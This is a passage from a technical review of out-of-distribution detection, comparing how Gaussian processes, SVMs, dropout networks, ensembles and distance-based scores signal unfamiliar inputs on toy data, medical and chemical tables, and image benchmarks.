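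The effect is extreme with coin-flip labels. A latent function that is zero everywhere fits such labels about as well as any function can, so fitting pushes v towards zero. When v is 0.01, the standard deviation far from the data is only 0.025. All the functions that remain plausible under the model are then nearly flat, and they agree everywhere. The labels near the origin have determined the function over the whole plane, much as in D'Angelo and Henning's example with only two possible functions.

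In the failed case, the variance is still guaranteed to return to its prior value v away from the data, but v is close to zero. Fixing v in advance would restore the contrast, since the variance would then fall near the training points and stay at v elsewhere. Confidence cannot replace the variance as a signal, because it is one half both inside and outside the data.

Evidential learning reached the same wrong combination by another route. With some settings it gave OOD inputs a probability of one half and an uncertainty near zero. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, e₁ and e₂, from which the method computes

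p = (e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₂ + 2), variance = p(1 − p) / (e₁ + e₂ + 3).

In a ReLU network, both amounts can grow with distance. If each reaches 500, p is one half but the standard deviation is only 0.016, as if the training data contained a thousand observations at that location.

Only the mixture model behaved as intended on this dataset, giving probabilities of about one half and a standard deviation close to 0.29 outside the data. It learns where the inputs lie as well as how their labels vary, so it can still locate the data when the labels are uninformative.

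### Two clusters and the line between two digits

Liu and colleagues tested Gaussian processes, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks on two compact clusters of 200 points each, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They used the entropy of the class probabilities as a score, with high entropy marking unfamiliar input. The Gaussian process had high entropy far from both clusters. The other two had high entropy only near the decision boundary, even when the Bayesian neural network used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Adding layers, widening them to as many as 10,000 units and switching the activation function did not alter the main result for the dropout network.

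In the main text, Liu and colleagues define the dropout score as the entropy of the average prediction, but in the appendix they refer to the average entropy of 100 predictions. If half the predictions give orange a probability of 0.99 and half give blue 0.99, the entropy of the average prediction is 0.69, its maximum, while the average entropy is only 0.06. The average entropy leaves out disagreement between predictions, which is the part most relevant to missing data. Far from the boundary the predictions agree, so the two versions would give the same score.

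Next, they trained the models on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 and created new images along the line

t·x¹ + (1 − t)·x⁰,

where x⁰ is a picture of a 0 and x¹ a picture of a 1. At t = 0.5 the image is an even blend. Values of t below 0 or above 1 continue the line past the two originals, and Liu and colleagues went as far as −1 and 2. Averaged over 100 pairs of images, every method had its highest uncertainty near the even blend. Beyond the originals, only the Gaussian process was uncertain.

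This test moves in the direction in which a network should fail. If the network's log-odds are −5 at the 0 and +5 at the 1 and change linearly between and beyond them, they are 0 at the blend and +15 at t = 2. The network then scores the extrapolated image as an exaggerated 1. That image may contain pixel values that no real image could have, so the result demonstrates the mechanism better than it predicts failures in use.

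Liu and colleagues first trained a network on the two digits, then fitted the Gaussian process to 20 features from the network's second layer rather than to the pixels. The Gaussian process's success therefore depended on those features moving away from their training values as t grew.

Monte Carlo dropout did detect another kind of unfamiliar image, digits absent from training. Its average uncertainty was 0.037 on test images of 0 and 0.020 on images of 1, the two digits in the training data. On the other eight digits it ranged from 0.330 for the digit 2 to 0.496 for the digit 5. The gap is large, although averages don't give a detection rate. A plausible reason for it is that the unfamiliar digits share strokes with both training classes and so fall between them, where the network is unsure.

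In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a larger network with dropout on CIFAR10 and gave it photographs from CIFAR100. Averaging 20 dropout predictions improved on a single prediction, but the network still assigned high confidence to many of the unfamiliar photographs. Liu and colleagues did not test a Gaussian process here, so the experiment doesn't show that one would have done better on photographs.

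Other small experiments support the two-cluster findings. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) reports that a network trained on two interlocking half-moons made confident predictions almost everywhere except near the decision boundary. When 2,000 OOD points were added to its training data, it learned to reject locations further out.

The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) compares six methods on 800 points in two clusters. Gaussian process regression and a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process both had high uncertainty far from the data. The latter is a network that limits how much its layers can distort distances and ends in an approximate Gaussian process. Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and an ordinary network with a Gaussian process on its features all had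 low uncertainty at points quite far from the data. Liu and colleagues' Gaussian process on features did detect extrapolated digits, so fitting one to a network's features evidently detects extrapolation in some cases but not others.

The sixth method in the tutorial, a Bayesian neural network with an independent normal distribution for each weight, had the opposite weakness. Its uncertainty rose with distance but was as low in the gap between the clusters as near the data.

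### Different scores for different outliers

In the experiments above, most OOD points lie beyond the outer edge of the data. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, trained a network on two half-moons and tested it on three clusters of outliers, A, B and C. They compared four scores, three of which they computed on the network's last-layer features:

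| Score | Value meant to mark unfamiliar input | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from all the training data | High | A, which lies far from the data |
| Reconstruction error from a principal component analysis of each class | High | A and B |
| Confidence | Low | Those on or near the class boundary |
| Mixture of labels among the nearest neighbours | High | C, whose neighbours come from both classes |

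The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the mean, in units of the data's spread in that direction. The toy example used one mean for both classes together, which makes the space between them look familiar. Suppose two clusters on a line have centres at −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 0.5. Their joint mean is 0 and their joint standard deviation is about 2.06. A point at 0, in the empty gap, has a distance of 0, while the centre of either cluster has a distance of 0.97, so the score ranks the gap as more familiar than the training data.

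Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a class varies most, and the reconstruction error is the part of a point that those directions leave out. This error can detect a point off the class's main axis, even one no further out than the training data, but not a point along that axis.

The mixture of labels is the nearest-neighbour vote again, so it predictably missed the two clusters whose neighbours all share a label.

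At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution points, combining confidence with Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.3% of the outliers. Combining the label mixture with reconstruction error accepted 4.1%, and combining all four scores accepted 0.5%. These rates depend on how many points Kaur and colleagues put in each cluster, and more points in cluster A would have favoured the first pair. But the scores missed different outliers, so no single score marked the whole edge of the data. In their main experiments, Kaur and colleagues learned the combined detector's weights from a small sample of OOD inputs, which users often don't have.

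AWS Fortuna's software tutorial *Two-moons Classification* has a similar pair of maps. The Mahalanobis distance on a network's features was high far away but too low close to the half-moons and between them. A score based on a separate density for each class was high in these areas too. But the code sets the upper limit of the second map's colour scale from the Mahalanobis scores, so the two maps aren't strictly comparable.

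### A line, a circle and a haystack

None of these comparisons includes a support vector machine. In *phepy*, Tyree, Rupp and colleagues (2025) include a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel in their three toy examples. In the first, two groups of training points lie along a line. In the second, the points follow a wavy circle with nothing inside. The third, which they call the haystack, has ten features, one of which never varies in training. A detector should reject any input in which that feature has a different value. The table gives the AUROC for five of their detectors.

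| Detector | Line | Circle | Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.479 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.637 | 0.455 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.827 | 0.999 | 0.558 |
| Gaussian process uncertainty | 0.878 | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.000 | 0.502 | 0.590 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours. The Gaussian process used only a tenth of the training points, to keep the computation manageable.

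The one-class SVM did badly even though it provably rejects every sufficiently distant input. That guarantee doesn't cover the empty space inside a circle of data. Suppose the training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and all have equal weight. With γ = 0.5, the average similarity to them is 0.61 at the centre and 0.47 on the circle, so the SVM scores the empty centre as more familiar than the data. With γ = 5, the figures are 0.007 and 0.13, and the ranking is correct. The poor result may therefore be due more to the kernel width than to one-class SVMs in general.

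Most distance scores fail on the haystack for another reason. If the nine varying features are independent and each has a variance of 1, two random training points are typically about 4.24 apart. Changing the constant feature by 0.4 increases that distance to 4.26, which is too small an increase to stand out from the ordinary variation. The Mahalanobis distance should in principle be ideal here, since any change in a feature with no variance is infinitely large relative to its spread. But a covariance matrix that contains a zero variance can't be inverted, and a common workaround ignores the feature, which would explain an AUROC near chance.

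The Gaussian process did best across the three examples, but its 0.967 on the haystack overstates its performance there. Tyree and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of a detector's total in-distribution score that went to truly in-distribution points. The Gaussian process's precision on the haystack was only 0.168.

The Gaussian process has a lower AUROC on the line partly because of how Tyree and colleagues label the points. They count the whole line as in-distribution, including the empty stretch between the two groups, because the quantity to predict depends only on position along the line. The Gaussian process was confident only around the two groups. If in-distribution means probable under the training distribution, its low confidence in the gap was correct, and the perfect score of principal component analysis overstates that method's performance, because it can't detect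 the gap.

### Agreement and apparent disagreement

The toy studies agree most clearly about Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel. Entropy, the standard deviation of the class probability and the variance of the prediction all rise outside the data, provided the fitted output variance doesn't collapse. The agreement doesn't extend to the kernels that correspond to common networks. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) also found these kernels unsuited to out-of-distribution detection in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*

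Gruber and Buettner's plots show low uncertainty for a Gaussian process away from the data, in apparent contradiction to this, because they measured variation between refits. That variation vanishes away from the data, where every refit predicts one half. A detector that flags high values would therefore accept a distant point with their score and reject it with any of the other three.

The studies also seem to disagree about networks. Gruber and Buettner found values that grow with distance along a boundary that extends beyond the data, while Grefsrud and colleagues found uncertainties near zero in a task with no such boundary. Liu and colleagues found high entropy near the boundary, which is consistent with both results. The difference between raw outputs and class probabilities may also explain why a Bayesian network's uncertainty rose with distance in the engineering tutorial but not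 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Kaur and colleagues use "uncertainty" for both distance from the data and a divided vote. Their scores for the two detect different clusters, so a claim that OOD inputs have high uncertainty may be true for only one of them. The table gives the score and its direction for each study.

| Study | Model | Score | Value meant to mark unfamiliar input | Result on unfamiliar inputs |
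|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber and Buettner | Gaussian process and SVM | Variation of logits between refits | High | Low far from the data |
| Gruber and Buettner | Neural network | Variation of logits between refits | High | High mainly along the extended boundary |
| Grefsrud and colleagues | Gaussian process | Standard deviation of class probability | High | High, but near 0 when the classes are identical |
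| Grefsrud and colleagues | ReLU networks, four methods | Standard deviation of class probability | High | Near 0, with a few erratic exceptions |
| Grefsrud and colleagues | Dirichlet process mixture | Standard deviation of class probability | High | High |
| Liu and colleagues | Gaussian process | Entropy | High | High |
| Liu and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | Entropy | High | Low on extrapolated digits, high on unseen ones |
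| Kaur and colleagues | Network features | Mahalanobis distance | High | High only for the distant cluster |
| Kaur and colleagues | Neural network | Confidence | Low | Low only near the boundary |
| Kaur and colleagues | Nearest neighbours on network features | Mixture of labels | High | High only between the classes |
| Tyree and colleagues | One-class SVM | Output | Low | AUROC from 0.48 to 0.80 |
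| Tyree and colleagues | Gaussian process | Predictive uncertainty | High | AUROC from 0.88 to 1.00 |

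## Evidence from real data with few features

If the toy results hold beyond two dimensions, they are more likely to hold for tables with tens or hundreds of features than for images with thousands of pixels. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, chemistry and medicine, with 9 to 1,522 features per input.

### Unseen road signs

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues compared seven classifiers on images relevant to self-driving cars. They described each road sign with 200 numbers, each measuring how well part of the image matched a small template.

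The classifiers included two SVMs with Platt scaling and two Gaussian processes, with one linear and one RBF kernel in each pair. They also included the informative vector machine, a faster Gaussian process that keeps only part of the training set, here the most informative 40%. The others were a random forest of 500 trees and LogitBoost, which adds up 500 simple classifiers, each fitted to improve on the ones before.

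Grimmett and colleagues trained each of seven classifiers on 200 stop signs and 200 signs prohibiting lorries. All seven separated new images of these two signs perfectly. The researchers then gave the classifiers images of five other kinds of sign. The score was normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and should be high for unfamiliar input. The table gives the average score for each kind of sign over 40 repetitions.

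| Classifier | Mean entropy over the five unseen signs | Lowest and highest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 0.73 | 0.57 and 0.93 |
| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.93 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.72 | 0.54 and 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.39 and 0.90 |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 0.51 | 0.41 and 0.64 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 0.47 | 0.18 and 0.71 |
| LogitBoost | 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.06 |

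An entropy of 0.72 corresponds to a confidence of 0.80, and 0.02 to a confidence of 0.998.

The Gaussian processes were the most uncertain, as in the toy experiments, but the RBF kernel can't be the reason, because the linear kernel did just as well. In this test, averaging over many plausible boundaries seems to have mattered more than the kernel. The linear Gaussian process does this averaging without a kernel that falls with distance, and its entropy was clearly higher than that of the RBF SVM, which has such a kernel but uses a single boundary. Platt scaling also affects the SVM's entropy, however. With 200 features and 400 training images, many boundaries fit the data, and they can disagree about a sign that differs from both training signs.

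The RBF SVM's results resemble its theoretical limit. For one unseen sign, its entropy averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation between images of only 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the linear SVM. This is expected if most of those images were far enough from the training data for the output to be nearly constant.

The random forest did better than a single decision tree's behaviour would suggest. Each tree used only about 14 of the 200 features, so the trees could classify a sign differently if it resembled a stop sign in some features and a lorry sign in others.

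These averages don't show how well each classifier detects unfamiliar signs. Even LogitBoost's entropy of 0.02 could separate unseen signs from familiar ones if the familiar ones scored lower still. Uncertainty also depended on how similar the classes were. In one run, the classifiers were least uncertain about the speed limit sign, which Grimmett and colleagues attribute to its resemblance to the lorry sign.

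### Mistakes on the road

Grimmett and colleagues also trained the classifiers to detect traffic lights, pedestrians and cars, using 200, 950 and 198 features respectively. Here they tested error detection, by checking whether the classifiers were highly uncertain when they made mistakes. A classifier's accuracy did not predict how uncertain it was when wrong. On cars, the RBF SVM, the RBF Gaussian process and the informative vector machine all had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) of 0.790. But the Gaussian processes were more uncertain than the SVMs when they made mistakes. So was the random forest, though only because its probabilities were usually close to one half, even when it was right.

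Grimmett and colleagues originally concluded that Gaussian processes would therefore make safer decisions. They withdrew much of this claim in a corrigendum after finding a fault in the SVMs' calibration. The SVMs never returned probabilities between about 0.000001 and 0.0025, and some values that belonged in this range ended up below it.

If hitting an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, a car should drive on only when the probability of an obstacle is below about 0.001. At a probability of 0.002 it should stop, but the fault could reduce that estimate to less than 0.000001, and the car would drive on. With the fault corrected, the SVMs were still somewhat overconfident, but the differences between classifiers no longer had a consistent effect on decisions. No classifier avoided catastrophic decisions on all three data sets, and the linear Gaussian process made some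 on the cars data set.

### Molecules and the reliability of predictions

Chemists call the range of molecules on which a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of defining this domain for six classifiers on ten data sets. Seven of the data sets had 166 features, and the other three had 9, 41 and 1,522.

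Klingspohn and colleagues tested random forests, neural networks, SVMs, boosted decision stumps, nearest neighbours and linear discriminant analysis. They compared each classifier's own class probability with several novelty measures, which ignore the labels and measure how far a molecule is from its nearest training molecules.

The test molecules came from the same data sets as the training molecules, so this experiment tests how well each measure detects errors rather than unfamiliar molecules. A measure did well if it ranked reliable predictions above unreliable ones. The AUROC has an unusual baseline here. It combines the predicted class with the reliability ranking, so even a random reliability ranking scores the average of the classifier's accuracy on the two classes.

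With a random forest on the Ames data, which record whether molecules cause mutations, this baseline was 0.80 and the highest possible value was 0.96. Class probability reached 0.87. The best novelty measure, based on the angle between feature vectors, reached 0.81, and the distance to the fifth neighbour reached 0.79. The novelty measures therefore added almost no information beyond the predicted class. Averaged over the ten data sets, no novelty measure ranked above a confidence measure for any of the classifiers.

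The nearest-neighbour result is the most relevant to the toy experiments. The vote beat a random ranking on all ten data sets, but the distance to the fifth neighbour beat it on only six. This is consistent with the theory that distance is the better sign of unfamiliar input, because mistakes are most common near the boundary, where votes are split. Klingspohn and colleagues point out that an isolated molecule may be far from the boundary, and that distances are hard to use with so many features. They still consider novelty measures useful for recognising new kinds of molecule.

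### Intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) directly tested how models handle unfamiliar data. They trained models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, based on data from their first 48 hours in intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. For each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, they calculated six statistics over seven time periods, which gave 588 features.

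Ulmer and colleagues scored inputs by confidence, entropy, the standard deviation of the predicted probability and mutual information. They computed these scores for single networks, several kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network. For comparison, they included two models that learn only what the inputs look like. Probabilistic principal component analysis scores an input by its probability, and an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, scores it by the size of the reproduction error.

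To imitate corrupted data, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Larger factors should be easier to detect with a sensible uncertainty score, but for most of the networks, AUROC fell well below 0.5 with every score tested. The networks became more certain as the values became more extreme, as the theory of ReLU networks predicts.

The two input models were exceptions, as were the Bayesian network and an anchored ensemble. An anchored ensemble pulls each network towards its own random starting weights to keep the networks different. The Bayesian network's success is less impressive because its AUROC for predicting deaths on MIMIC-III was only 0.63, compared with about 0.85 for most of the others. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it fit the data poorly.

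They then left particular groups of patients out of training. In MIMIC-III, newborns were the only group that any method detected convincingly. Many patients in the other groups may not have been improbable under the training distribution, even though these groups differed from the remaining patients in many features. In eICU, for example, 81% of the features had significantly different averages for elective admissions. With large samples, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. With 10,000 patients in each group, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough, but a feature with that difference separates the groups with an AUROC of only 0.51.

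The groups also show why unfamiliarity and error need separate tests. For newborns, the models predicted deaths with an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.52, so a warning would have been valuable. But a standard network trained on eICU reached 0.87 on MIMIC-III patients, slightly better than its 0.84 on new eICU patients. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected every MIMIC-III patient, even though the network still ranked their risks well.

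### A larger benchmark on medical tables

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 24 detectors on eICU and on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. They used a plain network, a residual network (ResNet, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it) and a transformer adapted to tables. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors. In the last two columns, the training data are MIMIC-IV patients in a heart surgery unit or over 70, and the OOD inputs are all other MIMIC-IV patients.

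| Score | Trained on eICU, tested against MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested against eICU | Other care units | Other ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, plain network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Confidence, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
| Confidence, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour, ResNet features | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
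| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet features | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.516 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.553 |
| Probabilistic principal component analysis | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 |

Confidence failed badly when the OOD patients came from a different data set, and two of the networks trained on MIMIC-IV tended to be more confident on those patients than on MIMIC-IV patients. Distance and density scores did very well, but the test was easy, since Ulmer and colleagues found that eICU and the older MIMIC data barely overlapped when plotted together. The scores may partly be detecting differences in how hospitals record data rather than unusual patients.

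The transformer's confidence detected patients from other care units as well as any distance score in the table. For patients of other ages, every score was close to chance. Subtle shifts can still matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) reports that a medical model can become much less accurate within a couple of years of when its training data was collected.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also repeated the corruption test. On eICU, as the multiplier applied to one feature increased from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the AUROC of the plain network's confidence fell from 0.405 to 0.271 to 0.142. The AUROC of the local outlier factor rose from 0.844 to 0.894 to 0.905, and that of the deep Gaussian process rose from 0.639 to 0.805 to 0.887.

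The transformer's confidence rose too, from 0.509 to 0.713. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, which relates features to one another. Another possible cause is layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers and keeps the logits bounded. On a two-dimensional toy task, the transformer's confidence rose with distance from the data in some directions and fell in others, so the transformer only reduces the problem.

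Part of the difficulty at a factor of 10 comes from the test itself. After standardisation, a feature may roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero. If it does, multiplying it by 10 leaves about 24% of its values within three of the original standard deviations from the mean. No detector of unfamiliar input should be expected to find those inputs, because they are corrupted but not improbable.

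### What carries over from the toy tasks

Of the patterns seen in toy examples, the one with the strongest support from real tabular data is that ordinary networks grow more confident away from their training data. Refitting networks on resampled data didn't fix this. An ensemble of such networks, tested by Ulmer and colleagues, also failed the corruption test. This ensemble is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring Gruber and Buettner's variation between training sets, but its score was computed from probabilities, and the variation of its logits might have behaved differently.

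There is less evidence for Gaussian processes. They were uncertain about unseen road signs, but that test used 400 training images and the result didn't depend on the kernel. Ulmer and colleagues tried to train one on the medical data and gave up, because it couldn't handle the full data set and didn't reach useful solutions on parts of it. Size is a serious obstacle, since their eICU training set has about 26,650 stays and a full similarity matrix would have some 710 million entries. The deep Gaussian process avoids this problem with approximations and a learned representation, so its mixed results don't show how an exact Gaussian process would do.

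For SVMs, the road-sign data support only the prediction that the output is nearly constant, at a level that need not signal uncertainty. They don't show that an SVM's variation between refits could mark the edge of the training data in a real table, because nobody measured that variation there.

None of these studies included a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a transformer that is pretrained on many synthetic tables and then takes a labelled table as input to classify new rows. Its uncertainty about rows far from that table would depend on its pretraining. If the test rows in each synthetic table always came from the same distribution as the training rows, pretraining would not require the model to be highly uncertain far from the labelled data.

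### Feature scaling, mixed data types and correlation

On a plane, both coordinates usually have the same units and similar spreads, but medical tables combine features with very different ranges. Blood pH varies by fractions of a unit, while blood glucose can vary by tens of units. Without scaling, a dangerous drop of 0.5 in pH adds 0.25 to the squared distance between two patients, while a trivial difference of 5 in glucose adds 25. The pH would therefore barely affect the value of an RBF kernel.

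The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If pH has a standard deviation of 0.08, the drop adds 39. But standardisation is sensitive to bad data. If one of 1,000 records has 7.40 mistyped as 740, the standard deviation rises to about 23 and the same drop adds only 0.0005.

Even correct scaling doesn't preserve the behaviour of the toy kernels. With 588 independent standardised features, the squared distance between two random patients averages 1,176. The kernel with γ = 2 that Gruber and Buettner used for their SVM would give practically every pair of patients a similarity of zero, so every new patient would look unfamiliar. With γ = 1/588, the typical similarity is a reasonable 0.135, but the drop in pH lowers it only to 0.127. A wider kernel makes ordinary patients look familiar, but it also hides an extreme value in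 a single feature.

Because real features are correlated, patients lie closer to their nearest neighbours than they would if the features were independent. This is probably one reason why the local outlier factor detected single corrupted features better than expected from this calculation.

Correlated features also distort distances. In both medical studies, each measurement taken over time produces 42 related features, so a patient with a fast heart rate may differ in dozens of them at once. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tables also contain variables that don't change over time, and those have far less weight in the total distance.

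Ordinary distance from the average patient also misses unusual combinations. Suppose average heart rate over the whole period and over its first half have a correlation of 0.95. A patient two standard deviations above the mean on both is unremarkable, but one who is two above on the first and two below on the second is very unusual. Both patients are 2.8 standard deviations from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances, which take the correlation into account, are 2.0 and 12.6. Probabilistic principal component analysis also models correlations, which may be why it did so well against the other data set.

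Features with only two values cause a different problem. If 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, that feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so after standardisation a patient with the diagnosis is about ten units from everyone without it on that feature. A method that measures distance from the average patient would then flag patients with the diagnosis, even though the training data include such patients.

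Chemists often compare lists of chemical substructures using Tanimoto similarity, the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two molecules with 20 substructures each, 15 of them shared, have a similarity of 0.6. Two with four each and none shared have a similarity of 0. Euclidean distance treats the second pair as closer, because they differ in eight substructures while the first pair differs in ten. In Klingspohn and colleagues' comparison, Euclidean distances did slightly better than Tanimoto distances. But most of those results were no better than chance, and the test was of errors, so it doesn't settle which distance is better for recognising unfamiliar molecules.

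*SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, a model of skin toxicity, uses Tanimoto similarity for substructures and Euclidean distance for scaled numerical features. The Euclidean distance is measured to the average training molecule, and the limit is the largest distance in the training set. One extreme training molecule can therefore widen the accepted region in every direction. The method will also always accept molecules that fall in an empty gap near the average.

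Missing values can also make an unusual input look ordinary. Ulmer and colleagues replaced each missing value with the feature's average, which is zero after standardisation. A patient with few measurements therefore moves towards the centre of the data, where distance scores are lowest. Their data also include the number of measurements as a feature, which preserves some of the evidence that the patient is unusual.

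## Evidence from image classifiers

A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and larger photographs have tens of thousands. Distances between raw inputs were already awkward to use with a few hundred features, so image researchers usually take the score from a neural network's predictions instead, using the network's confidence or the disagreement among several networks. In the toy experiments these scores missed many unfamiliar inputs, because networks tended to agree with one another far from their training data. Results for images could differ, since pixels have a limited range and image space has far more dimensions than a plane.

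### Discarding uncertain photographs

Gruber and Buettner applied Bregman Information, the variation of a classifier's logits between fits, to CIFAR10 and to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They used ResNets with 20 layers for CIFAR10 and 50 for ImageNet. Without fresh training sets, they approximated the variation with either a deep ensemble of ten networks or test-time augmentation, in which the model classifies 20 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the same image. High values mark unfamiliar input with both methods.

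The procedure starts with a validation set of ordinary images. Each member of the ensemble produces one set of logits for each image, and the image's Bregman Information measures how much these sets vary. If two networks give three classes the logits (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), the Bregman Information is 1.28. If they give (4, 0, 0) and (8, 0, 0), it is only 0.01, because both assign a high probability to the same class.

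The user then chooses a quantile of the validation values as the threshold. With 10,000 validation images and the 0.93-quantile, the threshold is the 9,300th smallest value, so about 7% of ordinary images will exceed it. A new image whose value is above the threshold triggers a warning. Any other image goes to a single ResNet, which returns a class. Gruber and Buettner used one ResNet for this step even when they had ten, because averaging the ten would have made the classifier more accurate and obscured the effect of the score.

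To produce unfamiliar images, Gruber and Buettner corrupted test photographs with noise, blur, fog, snow, JPEG compression and other effects, at five levels of severity. They used a threshold on the score to discard images, then measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest. For severely corrupted images, accuracy returned to its validation level at a threshold that discards about 7% of ordinary images. When the score was a single network's confidence, the threshold had to discard about 14% of ordinary images. The plot with these figures has no dataset label, but Gruber and Buettner describe a CIFAR10 plot as similar.

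The two percentages are the shares of ordinary images discarded. The share of corrupted images discarded must be much larger. Suppose a network classifies 92% of ordinary images correctly but only 60% of corrupted ones. Even if only misclassified images were discarded, 35% of the corrupted images would have to be removed before accuracy on the rest reached 92%.

On ImageNet, it is unclear whether the method works while discarding at most 40% of ordinary images or only when it discards at least that many. Gruber and Buettner report success "upwards from the 0.6-quantile". Under their algorithm, that quantile discards 40% of ordinary images, and higher quantiles discard fewer. But according to the caption of the same plot, the method outperforms confidence at stricter thresholds, which discard more. Accuracy did vary less with the type and severity of corruption than when they discarded images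 by confidence.

On CIFAR10, the ensemble's advantage was larger when Gruber and Buettner measured the log-loss of the remaining images instead of their accuracy. This is partly to be expected, because Bregman Information is one of the terms that make up the average log-loss.

### Limits of the corruption test

Gruber and Buettner conclude that their low-dimensional findings hold "to some degree" for real images. The image tests included only neural networks, so they provide no evidence on the most distinctive finding from the toy data, that the plots for SVMs and Gaussian processes show where the data end. The tests support the narrower claim that a network's Bregman Information tends to be high for corrupted images that the network misclassifies.

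Corrupted images also keep their classes, and the classifier may still recognise a blurred cat. Accuracy after discarding rises when a score removes misclassified images, but it doesn't fall when the score accepts a corrupted image that the classifier gets right. A detector of unfamiliar input should flag that image too. Gruber and Buettner report no AUROC or FPR95 for separating corrupted images from clean ones, and none of their images belonged to a class missing from training.

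Another weakness of the comparison is that Bregman Information was computed from ten networks and confidence from only one. A fairer baseline would be the confidence of the ten networks' average prediction. If that baseline also needed to discard only about 7% of ordinary images, the gain would come from using an ensemble rather than from Bregman Information. Similarly, the natural baseline for test-time augmentation is the confidence of the average prediction over all 20 copies. Gruber and Buettner leave comparisons with the best existing methods to later work and describe their approximations as preliminary.

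Test-time augmentation also measures a different quantity from the toy plots. It measures how much the logits change when the image is shifted or flipped, with the training data and weights held fixed. A network that confidently assigns every crop of an unfamiliar object to the same wrong class will have a low score.

### Open boundaries in many dimensions

Gruber and Buettner hope that their score will work better on images than on two-dimensional data. This requires most images to lie near a boundary between classes, and the boundary to stay open in many directions instead of closing around the data. A boundary in a 3,072-dimensional space has 3,071 dimensions, so an image near it can change in many independent ways without moving towards either class.

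Adversarial examples give some support to the first condition. These are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the network's answer changes, so at least one boundary must pass close to the original image. The second condition is harder to check, and even if it holds, blur or fog may not move images in the open directions.

The accuracy results are also compatible with a simpler explanation. Corruption removes the details that distinguish one class from another, which moves an image towards the boundary between them. With two classes and log-odds that vary between networks with a standard deviation of 1, the Bregman Information is about 0.004 when the log-odds average 5 and about 0.11 when they average 0. The score is more than twenty times higher in the second case, although the networks' log-odds vary by the same amount.

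One could tell the two explanations apart by measuring the top class's average lead, and how much that lead varies between networks, as corruption gets worse. The variation should grow if images leave the data along an open boundary. If they only become ambiguous, the lead should shrink while the variation stays about the same.

### Pixel distances and network predictions under one protocol

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) made a broader comparison in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, testing distances between raw images alongside scores from networks. Their protocol uses three datasets at a time. They train the classifier on the first, choose the detector's threshold or other settings by comparing the first with the second, and test how well the detector separates the first from the third.

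The third dataset matters because a threshold that suits one kind of outlier may not suit another. Suppose ordinary images have distances below 1 and random noise has distances around 10. A threshold of 8 separates them perfectly but accepts an unfamiliar photograph at a distance of 3. To show how large this effect can be, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network directly to tell the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. Guessing would give 50%, because the test uses equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images.

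Every method was run on the same 308 combinations of datasets. The smallest images, of handwritten digits and clothing, have 784 numbers each. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 images have 3,072, TinyImagenet images have 12,288 and STL10 images have 27,648. The table shows how the main methods compared.

| Method | Score | Value meant to mark unfamiliar input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the most likely class | Low | Below nearest neighbours on average |
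| ODIN | Confidence after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image | Low | Best overall, but below 80% on average |
| SVM on logits | Output of an SVM trained to separate ordinary logits from outliers' logits | Learned from the outliers | Above dropout and the ensemble |
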